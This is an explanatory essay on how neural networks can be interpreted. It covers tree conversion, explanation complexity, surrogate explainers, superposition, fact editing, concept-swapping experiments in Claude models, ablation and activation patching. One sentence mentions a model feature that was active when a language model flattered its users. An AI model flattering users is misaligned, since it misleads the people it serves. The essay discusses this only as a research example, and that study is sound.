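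Each unit can double the number of branches, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Twenty units allow about a million, and 64 allow about 18 billion billion. Many of these patterns may be impossible. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to output the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but only five remain after removing contradictory branches, such as one for numbers that are both below −1.16 and above 0.32.

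Those five leaves explain the network very well. The network divides the number line into five intervals and uses a different straight line in each. Above 1, for example, it outputs 3.47x − 2.83. This is close to x² within the training range, but for an input of 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. The formulas also show that the network outputs negative "squares" for inputs between roughly −0.12 and 0.21. Someone who tested only a few inputs might have missed both problems.

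It is much less clear what the tree for a large network would explain. In the breast-tissue network, a test would typically compare a weighted sum of many pixels with zero, and nobody has a name for that sum. The path for one mammogram would contain the same arithmetic as the printout of the network's calculation, in a different order. The tree is also not symbolic in the full sense, because its conditions were not designed to stand for concepts.

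The tree also differs from the network in its internal steps. A unit in the network's second layer works on the outputs of the first layer, whereas the tree recalculates everything from the original inputs. An engineer can change one activation in the network to see what would happen, but the tree may have no corresponding value to change.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, by Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), describes a faster way to do the conversion. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand. They use them mainly to calculate how much each input matters, and expect difficulties with larger tasks such as image recognition. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, get simpler paths by leaving out contributions they judge too small to matter.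 The result is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the original network, despite the paper's title, because a hundred omitted contributions of 0.01 add up to 1.

A decision tree can also be converted into a network. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) includes a proof that a three-layer network of a certain kind can reproduce any decision tree exactly, with one first-layer neuron for each test. A lender could therefore turn a readable tree into a network, or a network into an unreadable tree, without changing any decisions.

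### How hard is it to answer questions about a model?

A more precise way to compare models is to ask how much computing it takes to answer a particular question about a model's decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for decision trees (in a slightly generalised form), single neurons and multilayer ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

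| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | fast | harder still |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to "yes"? | fast | hard | hard |

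Most of these questions are easy to answer for a single neuron, because we can rank the facts by weight. Lender B's neuron refuses an applicant when 2N + D + M is at least 3. For the applicant with debt, a missed payment and no guarantor, changing the heaviest fact, the missing guarantor, reverses the decision. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we add facts from the heaviest down until they guarantee a total of 3, which gives the missing guarantor and the debt. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so ranking the inputs doesn't work.

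The last row is an exception to the idea that linear models are the easiest to interpret. Counting the combinations that push a weighted sum over a threshold is hard, although fast methods can approximate the count well for a single neuron. Under the usual assumptions, no such methods exist for networks. Barceló and colleagues also found that the smallest change is harder to find in deeper networks. Under a further assumption, and for weights of limited precision, their result implies that finding it is harder in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

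These results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't show that symbolic systems in general are easier. Part of the proof is that a network can imitate any logical formula. For example, a ReLU unit can act as an AND by adding up n inputs, each 0 or 1, and subtracting n − 1, so that it outputs 1 if all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This gives networks a difficulty that arbitrary logical formulas, and therefore unrestricted rule systems, already have. In all of these, checking whether some facts guarantee a "yes" is essentially the kind of problem that took the SAT solver 35,000 hours.

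Later papers extend this approach to other models and questions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate effects. *Hard to Explain* (2024) covers explanations that need to hold only for realistic inputs, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) covers explanations that hold with some probability instead of being guaranteed.

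Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability, and there are reasons to be cautious about applying their results to human understanding. One is that the results are about the worst case in a whole class of models. Some networks are tiny, and computers regularly solve large problems from classes that are hard in the worst case. Another is that "fast" is relative to the size of the model. If we convert a network with 20 units into a tree, the tree might have a million leaves, and we can answer most of the questions quickly only relative to that size.

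The answer may also be useless to a person. A computer could quickly find that 400 particular facts guarantee a refusal, but the applicant would not understand the decision any better. The results show that some explanations may be impractical to obtain, even for someone with complete access to the network. This limits our understanding by limiting what computers can find out for us, rather than what people can grasp.

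### Surrogate models

When an exact answer is too hard to find or too long to read, researchers often settle for an approximation. One such approximation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that they fit to imitate another model's outputs and offer as an explanation. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists an early example, ANN-DT, a 1999 algorithm for extracting decision trees from networks. In a related method called distillation, engineers train a small tree on a network's outputs. Aytekin objects that such trees are only approximations and perform poorly on the network's task.

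The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. As a surrogate for Lender A or B, the rule "refuse anyone without a guarantor" matches the lender for seven of the eight possible combinations of facts, a fidelity of 87.5%. It is wrong only about applicants who have no guarantor but also no debt and no missed payments. If 40% of real applicants fit that description, the rule's fidelity among real applicants is 60%. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the cases used to calculate it.

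Many surrogates approximate the model only for inputs close to the one being explained. LIME, from 2016, makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the facts in the input one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

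We can work out both for the applicant with all three facts, starting from someone with none of them. In four of the six orders in which we can add the facts, the missing guarantor turns approval into refusal. The debt does so in one order and the missed payment in the other. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If we fit a weighted sum to all eight combinations, counting each equally, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. LIME counts close copies more heavily, which would change these numbers again.

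So the missing guarantor is four times as important as the debt by one method and three times by the other. Both figures are valid because "importance" has no single meaning. But each method uses only inputs and outputs, so it gives the same answer for both lenders. At Lender A, they rate the missed payment as important as the debt, although it was not an actual cause of the refusal.

Monke and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and similar methods with importance scores calculated from their exact trees. The scores differed, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Where the researchers knew the right answer in advance, only their own method matched it. They admit that such a comparison may favour whichever definition of importance one prefers, so the results are stronger evidence that the methods disagree than that theirs is right. They also cite other researchers who manipulated LIME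 and SHAP into giving misleading explanations.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates are the wrong response to a black box. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is sometimes wrong. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives a wrong account in one case out of ten, which she thinks is enough to stop people trusting either model. She recommends building an interpretable model instead.

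She adds that even a very accurate surrogate may use different information from the model it imitates. Most programs that predict whether someone will be arrested again rely on age and criminal history and do not use race directly. In the data she discusses, race correlates with both, so a surrogate might predict the program's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear that the program predicted he would reoffend because he is black, though the program did not base its prediction on his race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

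The first half of the dilemma assumes that a perfect surrogate would be as convenient as the original. Aytekin's trees are perfectly faithful, but they are enormous for all but small networks, so engineers would keep the network. A faithful explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. "No guarantor and debt" is always a sufficient reason for Lender B to refuse, but it isn't enough to run the lender's business. The dilemma therefore applies to separate models that imitate an entire black box, which Rudin mostly has in mind, but not to exact statements about a single decision.

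The second half is also open to objection, because we can often check whether a surrogate is wrong about a particular applicant's decision by running both models and comparing the outputs. Páez, who favours surrogates, could add that a subway map is useful although it gets the distances wrong. But matching outputs do not show that the reasons match. The surrogate "refuse anyone without a guarantor" gives the right decision for the applicant with all three facts but leaves out the debt, which was an actual cause of the refusal at Lender A. That sort of omission is harmless to a passenger choosing a train, but Rudin's worry seems justified for a defendant who wants to challenge a prediction.

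### Do interpretable models predict as well?

Rudin's advice is easy to accept if interpretable models are as accurate as the alternatives. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

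1. male and aged 18 to 20;
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
3. someone with more than three previous offences.

The two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute on this data.

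The example has limited relevance to neural networks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard machine learning algorithm. The comparison suggests that most of the 130 factors added little, but it does not test rules against a neural network.

Her more general claim is that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments, deep networks are often no more accurate than much simpler models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them, which is easier with a simple model. This evidence is useful, but much of it comes from her own projects, and her claim allows for exceptions that could matter to a particular lender or hospital.

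She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks some kinds of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a person or the model supplies the concepts. In the lending examples, somebody has already turned a person's history into "missed payments: 1", so a few rules are enough. A mammogram is a grid of brightness values, and a model has to learn the useful features from it. The 2026 manuscripts are a more extreme case, since no known short list of rules could write even one of them.

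Rudin proposes banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even people who reject the first proposal have a reason to support the second, because it would replace general impressions about accuracy with a measurement for each case.

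## Whether symbols and distributed representations act as causes

The Kalmykovs favour symbolic AI because each symbol stands for a concept, so the program's trace seems to show which concepts led to a decision. But a concept can cause a decision only if it makes a difference to what the program does.

### Renaming a symbol

Drew McDermott's 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" is about the bad habits of his fellow AI researchers. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, one of the three main mistakes the essay describes is the "wishful mnemonic". A programmer gives part of a program a name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL (the examples in Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*), and people then assume, without evidence, that the part understands something or has a goal.

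We can find out how much a name contributes by changing it. Suppose a lender's program has two rules:

1. If yearly income is below 20,000, add LOW-INCOME.
2. If LOW-INCOME and HAS-DEBT, refuse.

As with "X17" earlier, replacing LOW-INCOME with G0012 throughout changes no decision, so the name does not cause the decisions. But if G0012 replaces LOW-INCOME only in rule 1, rule 2 never fires, and some people get loans that the lender would have refused. The decisions depend causally on the same string appearing in both rules, because that is how a low income leads to a refusal.

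Someone who defends symbols can reply that these connections also give the symbol its meaning. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of how internal states represent things. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions. On the use principle, what it represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Both principles support reading G0012 as low income, since the program adds it exactly when the recorded income is low and then counts it against the applicant. On this view, a symbol's name can also be wrong. If a typing error made rule 1 read the expenses column, LOW-INCOME would represent low expenses.

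But the connections inside the program are not enough to fix the meaning of its terms. If every term were renamed, the first three lending rules could be about water. They could say that if the reservoir holds at least three times the yearly demand, and the pipes have had no leaks in two years, then hosepipes are allowed. The rules are about loans because the numbers come from people's bank records and the output determines who gets money. Chalmers notes that on the most popular theories, the content of an internal state depends partly on the system's environment. If those theories are right, a complete trace of the program would not be enough to determine what its symbols represent.

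The meaning still has no effect while the program runs, because the engine would treat the strings the same way whatever they meant. Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes could give meaning a role in causal explanation. He argued that what a state indicates can explain why a system is arranged to give that state its effects. The lender connected LOW-INCOME to refusals because the string would indicate low incomes. Dretske was mainly interested in animals that learn, and his argument seems to fit trained networks at least as well as hand-written rules. Training may strengthen a unit's effect on refusals because, in the examples, the unit was active when borrowers failed to repay.

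The best defence of symbols as causes relies on their links to the world and how they are used, but a pattern of activity in a neural network could also have such links and uses. It is still unclear whether networks contain patterns separate enough to count as causes.

### Exact laws below the level of concepts

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gave an influential account of how concepts relate to the units of a connectionist network, which is a neural network used to model the mind. A symbolic model has one symbol for a concept such as "dog", while a network typically has many "subsymbols", which are the activities of individual units. These correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

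Smolensky distinguishes a conceptual level of description from a subconceptual one. The laws are exact at the subconceptual level, where equations determine each unit's activity from that of its neighbours. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are approximately correct. The network satisfies many "soft" constraints at once, any of which can be outweighed by others, and the result often looks as if it followed a "hard" rule. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) reports that Smolensky compares the relation between the two kinds of model to that between classical and quantum mechanics.

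The lending neuron from the beginning, which weighs income against missed payments, illustrates part of this. With repayments of 8,000, the rule "a missed payment causes a refusal" is correct for incomes between 20,000 and 35,000. Below that range the neuron refuses everybody, and above it one missed payment is not enough to cause a refusal. The neuron's formula is correct for every income, and the rule is an approximation. In the networks that Smolensky has in mind, the quantities in the exact formula usually don't have names like "income".

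It doesn't follow that only the units cause anything. For an applicant with an income of 30,000, the missed payment is a but-for cause of the refusal, even though the rule about missed payments has exceptions. An intervention requires a variable that someone can change, not an exact law. The missed payment is an input, which anybody can change, but someone has to find a concept inside a network before changing it.

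### An argument that there is nothing to find

Ramsey and colleagues argued that in some networks there is no separate state to find. Their conclusion is about human minds:

1. Everyday explanations of what people do cite beliefs, which are separate states with meanings and effects.
2. When several beliefs would each be enough to lead someone to a conclusion, there is usually a fact about which of them actually did.
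3. In some networks, the information about each proposition is spread over the whole network, and each weight carries information about many propositions.
4. In such a network, no state stands for one proposition and can act while the states for other propositions stay idle.
5. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs of the everyday kind.

Their example for the second step is Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is no longer running, and either fact would show the butler is lying. Clouseau may have thought only of the train, although he has long known about the hotel. Similarly, Lender A's rule 1 fired and rule 2 did not, although rule 2 would have led to the same refusal.

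For the third step, the researchers built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They wrote each proposition as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

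Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a symbolic model of memory, the added proposition would be easy to locate and delete. But many of the weights differed between the two networks, and no particular part of the second network corresponded to the added proposition. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one proposition played a role in its answer about another.

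The argument also needs a reason to conclude that beliefs would not exist, rather than that they would be different from what people thought. Astronomers still believed in planets after they gave up Ptolemy's theory, but physicists concluded that caloric, the fluid once supposed to be heat, did not exist, because nothing in the new theory resembled it. The researchers think beliefs would be like caloric, though they admit that this is a judgement call.

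They defend only the conditional in the last step and take no position on whether human memory is like their network. The fact that the network is a toy therefore does not count against their argument.

### Two facts in the same two weights

An even smaller network shows that the fourth step does not follow from the third. Suppose a network with two inputs and one output stores customers' credit limits in thousands. Ann's code is (1, 1) and her limit is 6. Bob's code is (1, −1) and his limit is 2. With weights of 4 and 2, the network outputs 4 + 2 = 6 for Ann and 4 − 2 = 2 for Bob, so it uses both weights for each customer's limit.

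Yet we can split the weights into two parts:

(4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1).

The first part stores Ann's limit and the second stores Bob's. When Ann's code is the input, the first part contributes 3 + 3 = 6 and the second contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so Bob's record doesn't affect the result. Removing the second part changes both weights. Bob's limit falls to 0, but Ann's stays at 6.

Ramsey and colleagues note that a computer can scatter a sentence across its memory and still erase it without affecting any other. They concede that a hidden encoding of this sort in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to critics to show that one is likely.

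They also consider the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. They reply that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. Another suggestion is that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but they can't see how one such disposition could be active in a given inference while another is idle. In the credit network, at least, this can happen, because Bob's part of the weights contributes nothing to Ann's limit.

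Andy Clark replied that causes can be found at levels other than individual weights and units, because statistical analysis of a network's activity can reveal groupings that are invisible in any single weight. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel gave a concrete counterexample to the assumption that when the weights encoding one representation are active, every other representation that shares those weights is active too. A network can therefore store facts in the same weights and still use them separately. Experiments are needed to determine whether large trained networks do so.

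### Superposition and sparse features

In the credit network, Ann's and Bob's codes are at right angles, so their records do not interfere. With only two inputs, no third code can be at right angles to both. If Carol's code is (1, 0), the network gives her a limit of 4, and removing Bob's part lowers it to 3.

A space with thousands of dimensions contains a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks use these directions to represent more concepts than they have units. Each concept would have a direction that involves many units, and interference would stay low because only a few concepts are active at a time. This would be a distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps encode many items. It would also explain why researchers often cannot say what a single unit represents.

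To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that takes in the activations of one layer and learns to reproduce them. Its middle layer is very large, but training keeps almost all of its units at zero, so each set of activations becomes a combination of a few active "features". Chalmers describes a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time.

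One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. The feature therefore did well on both of Chalmers's principles, information and use, and the test of use was an intervention. The bridge was represented by a direction in the original model rather than by any single unit, and changing that direction changed what the model wrote.

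This is a problem for the inference from "the units have no clear meaning" to "no state has a clear meaning", but the evidence is patchy. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude did much of the interpreting. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature. A feature that was active when the model flattered users might show that the model had a concept of flattery, or only that it was flattering them. In any case, having a concept falls short of having a belief. As Chalmers points out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

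### Changing one fact

A more direct test of the 1990 argument is to change one of a network's stored facts and leave the others alone. Kevin Meng and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2022. As Chalmers describes it, they gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the final layer, restoring a middle layer had the largest effect.

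They then adjusted the weights in that part of the model so that it answered "Rome". The principle was similar to that of the credit network. They treated the layer as a memory that stores many associations in the same weights, and added a correction for one of them. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, which suggests the edit changed more than a single phrase.

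However, when the input was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". Edits could also depend on particular words, so that "cheese" and the French "fromage" behaved as if they were unrelated. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not have these gaps. A symbolic program that stores "located-in(Eiffel Tower, Rome)" can use the same expression to answer where the tower is and which tower is in Rome. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy complains that connectionism does not address its lack of "elaboration tolerance", his term for how easily a system can take on new information without a redesign. But symbolic programs do not automatically have this tolerance. If a programmer had written "to see the Eiffel Tower, fly to Paris" as a separate rule, changing the tower's location would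 not change the travel advice.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. An edit that produces "Rome" may work by overriding the stored fact instead of replacing it. Similarly, a lender could get Ann a loan by adding a final rule that approves anybody called Ann, without touching the rule that had refused her. The new rule's success would show that the end of the program can control the decision, but not that the reason for the refusal was there.

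In a more systematic later test, also from 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues checked whether models updated other facts that should change along with the edited one, and found that they often failed to. Editing gives some support to the idea that networks store facts separately enough to change one at a time. But an edit usually changes something narrower than a belief, and its success is poor evidence of where the network stored the original fact.

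### Logging what a system believes

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to describe AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be true. Its long-term goal is a "thought log", an ongoing list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

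He separates stored beliefs from active judgements, as the 1990 debate also had to. A person can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, and the equivalent in a network would be in its weights. An active judgement would be in its activations. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he allows for attitudes in a weaker sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

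So far, researchers have made the most progress with judgements about small artificial worlds. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the state of the board from the network's activations. The probes could detect whether there was a black piece on e4. This alone shows only a correlation, which the network might not use. But when the researchers altered the activations to indicate a white piece on e4, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece there.

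Another study examined how concepts combine. Given sentences about who lives where, one probe identified names, another identified countries, and a third matched each name to its country. Combining their outputs made it possible to reconstruct propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe relied on an earlier finding that when a model connects two items, the items' activations share values in a particular part.

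Probes are limited in practice because researchers need to know in advance which propositions are true to train them, and look only for what they already have in mind. It is also unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. A rule program's list of derived facts is much closer to a thought log than a probe's output is, if the program's symbols represent what their names suggest.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

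Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether concepts that a model never mentions can affect its answers. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

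J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Combining J with the model's output step gives a direction for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activations in a word's direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce that word now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could express in words, not just the word it is about to produce.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activations' values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, while leaving everything else unchanged, changed the answer to "6".

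Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained a little of the answer "8".

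The researchers also tested whether these directions affected the answer more than the rest of the activations did. They used another method to find a representation of each intermediate concept, then split it into a part made up of their word directions, which they call the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space values fixed, the effect of the remainder fell to 6%. So the part of a representation that accounts for the most variance does not necessarily have the most effect on the answer.

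A single concept could also serve several purposes, as a symbol does. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They often failed for number words, perhaps because the model does small calculations elsewhere.

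These results are compatible with Anthropic's summary of the research, which reports that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, because inserting "China" can redirect an answer that the model would have reached without the J-space. To find out whether a task depends on the J-space, researchers have to remove parts of it. When they removed the ten strongest J-space directions across a wide range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification hardly changed.

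The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many longer names and phrases. The researchers studied Anthropic's models, and independent evidence is still limited, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. The results concern active representations, so they do not show whether the weights contain separate long-term beliefs.

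The experiment closest to Clouseau's case used eight short passages. The model had to name a passage's language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four tasks. After "Spanish" was swapped with "French" there, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

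So the same representation was a cause in two tasks and had no effect in the other two, a distinction that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for their networks. But the model must have used some other information about the language to continue in Spanish. Whether it wrote in Spanish because it "believed" that the passage was Spanish depends on which of these representations counts as the belief. A programmer can avoid this ambiguity in a rule program by storing the language once and making every rule refer to it.

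## Finding causes inside a neural network by intervening on it

Researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside a language model and let the rest of the calculation run. Similar experiments can show which parts of a network affect its output, but combining many such results into a single account of how the network works is much harder.

### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

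A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what those parts do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon being explained. For example, an explanation of circulation describes the heart's chambers and valves, the contractions that push the blood, and the order in which the chambers contract.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this idea to convolutional image classifiers, the type of network that rates breast tissue. The parts include small grids of weights and the activations they produce. Their activities are multiplying, adding and discarding negative values. They are organised in layers, with early layers responding to edges and lines and later ones to more complex shapes. The network takes an image and outputs a probability for each category. Each part may be a smaller mechanism, and the explanation can stop at whatever parts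 its users find unproblematic.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as they would study organisms, even though people made them. During training, parts of a network take on roles that its programmers did not plan, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. They can divide a behaviour into simpler functions, look for the part that performs each function, and try to put the parts back together.

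One example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units inside CLIP that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels.

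Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that mechanistic explanations help researchers change a system because they identify the components responsible for a behaviour. They also warn against neglecting the behaviour itself. A network's pattern of mistakes can suggest which mechanism to look for, as CLIP's mistake with the apple does.

### Ablation and activation patching

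*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene on it. A researcher might observe that a neuron is active whenever an applicant has debt. But that neuron might have no effect on the rest of the network, and she can find out only by changing its activation.

One way to do this is ablation, which removes a component's contribution:

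1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but replace the component's activation with 0 or with its average over many inputs.
3. Compare the outputs. If they differ, the component made a difference for this input.

The network equivalent to Lender A's rules has three neurons. The debt neuron fires if the applicant has debt and no guarantor. The payment neuron fires if the applicant has missed a payment and has no guarantor, unless the debt neuron has fired. The output neuron produces a refusal if either of them fires. For an applicant with debt, no guarantor and no missed payments, the debt neuron fires and the lender refuses her. If we set the debt neuron to 0, the lender approves her, so that neuron made the difference.

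Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had for a different input:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace one activation with the saved value.
3. Check whether the output changes, and how.

Suppose the base is an applicant with debt and a guarantor, whom the lender approves. The source is the same applicant without the guarantor. Copying the debt neuron's activation from the source into the base changes the approval to a refusal. Since the two applicants differ only in whether they have a guarantor, the neuron must carry information about the guarantor, which ablation alone would not have shown. The Eiffel Tower experiment also used a kind of patching, in which researchers put original activations back into a run they had corrupted.

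### Removing transistors from a games console

These methods are hard to judge on a large network because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by testing the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers fully understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

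Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed for only one or two of the games. Some were needed only for *Donkey Kong*, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that these were the "Donkey Kong transistors".

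That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors perform simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and one game can depend on a function that the other games don't. Removing the transistor did cause the game to fail, but we learn very little from this about what the transistor does.

Engineers instead explain that the chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make other parts of the chip carry it out. For instance, an instruction might make the arithmetic unit add two stored numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could not recover this hierarchy by removing transistors or by the other methods they tried, even though they had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor and wire.

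This matters for comparing symbolic and neural systems because people designed every part of the processor for a purpose, yet removing parts revealed little about those purposes. So when the same method reveals little about a neural network, the fault may lie with the method rather than the network.

The experiment is less discouraging than it may sound. A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers often study neural networks on narrow tasks for this reason. Patching is also more precise than removal, because it changes what a part contributes without removing it.

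### Layers that compensate for each other

The opposite mistake is to see that the output stays the same without a part and conclude that the part does nothing. For the applicant with debt, a missed payment and no guarantor, setting the debt neuron to 0 lets the payment neuron fire instead, so the lender still refuses her. A researcher relying on this ablation would wrongly conclude that the debt neuron had played no part in the refusal.

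McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in large language models in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), another layer compensated. Randomly switching units off during training might encourage a network to develop backups, but the effect also appeared in models trained without this method.

They also found that some late layers reduce the probability of the word the model currently ranks highest. If an earlier layer that promotes this word is removed, a late layer may suppress the word less, so the final output may change less than it otherwise would. This would hide part of the earlier layer's contribution even though no other component had taken over its function.

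As with Lender A's rules, the solution is to hold the backup at the value it actually had. In a language model, researchers can freeze later layers at their original values while they remove an earlier one, which lets them measure the earlier layer's direct contribution separately from the total effect of removing it. An engineer who plans to delete the layer needs to know the total effect, while someone explaining a particular output usually wants to know the direct contribution.

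### Does the network add the first two numbers first?

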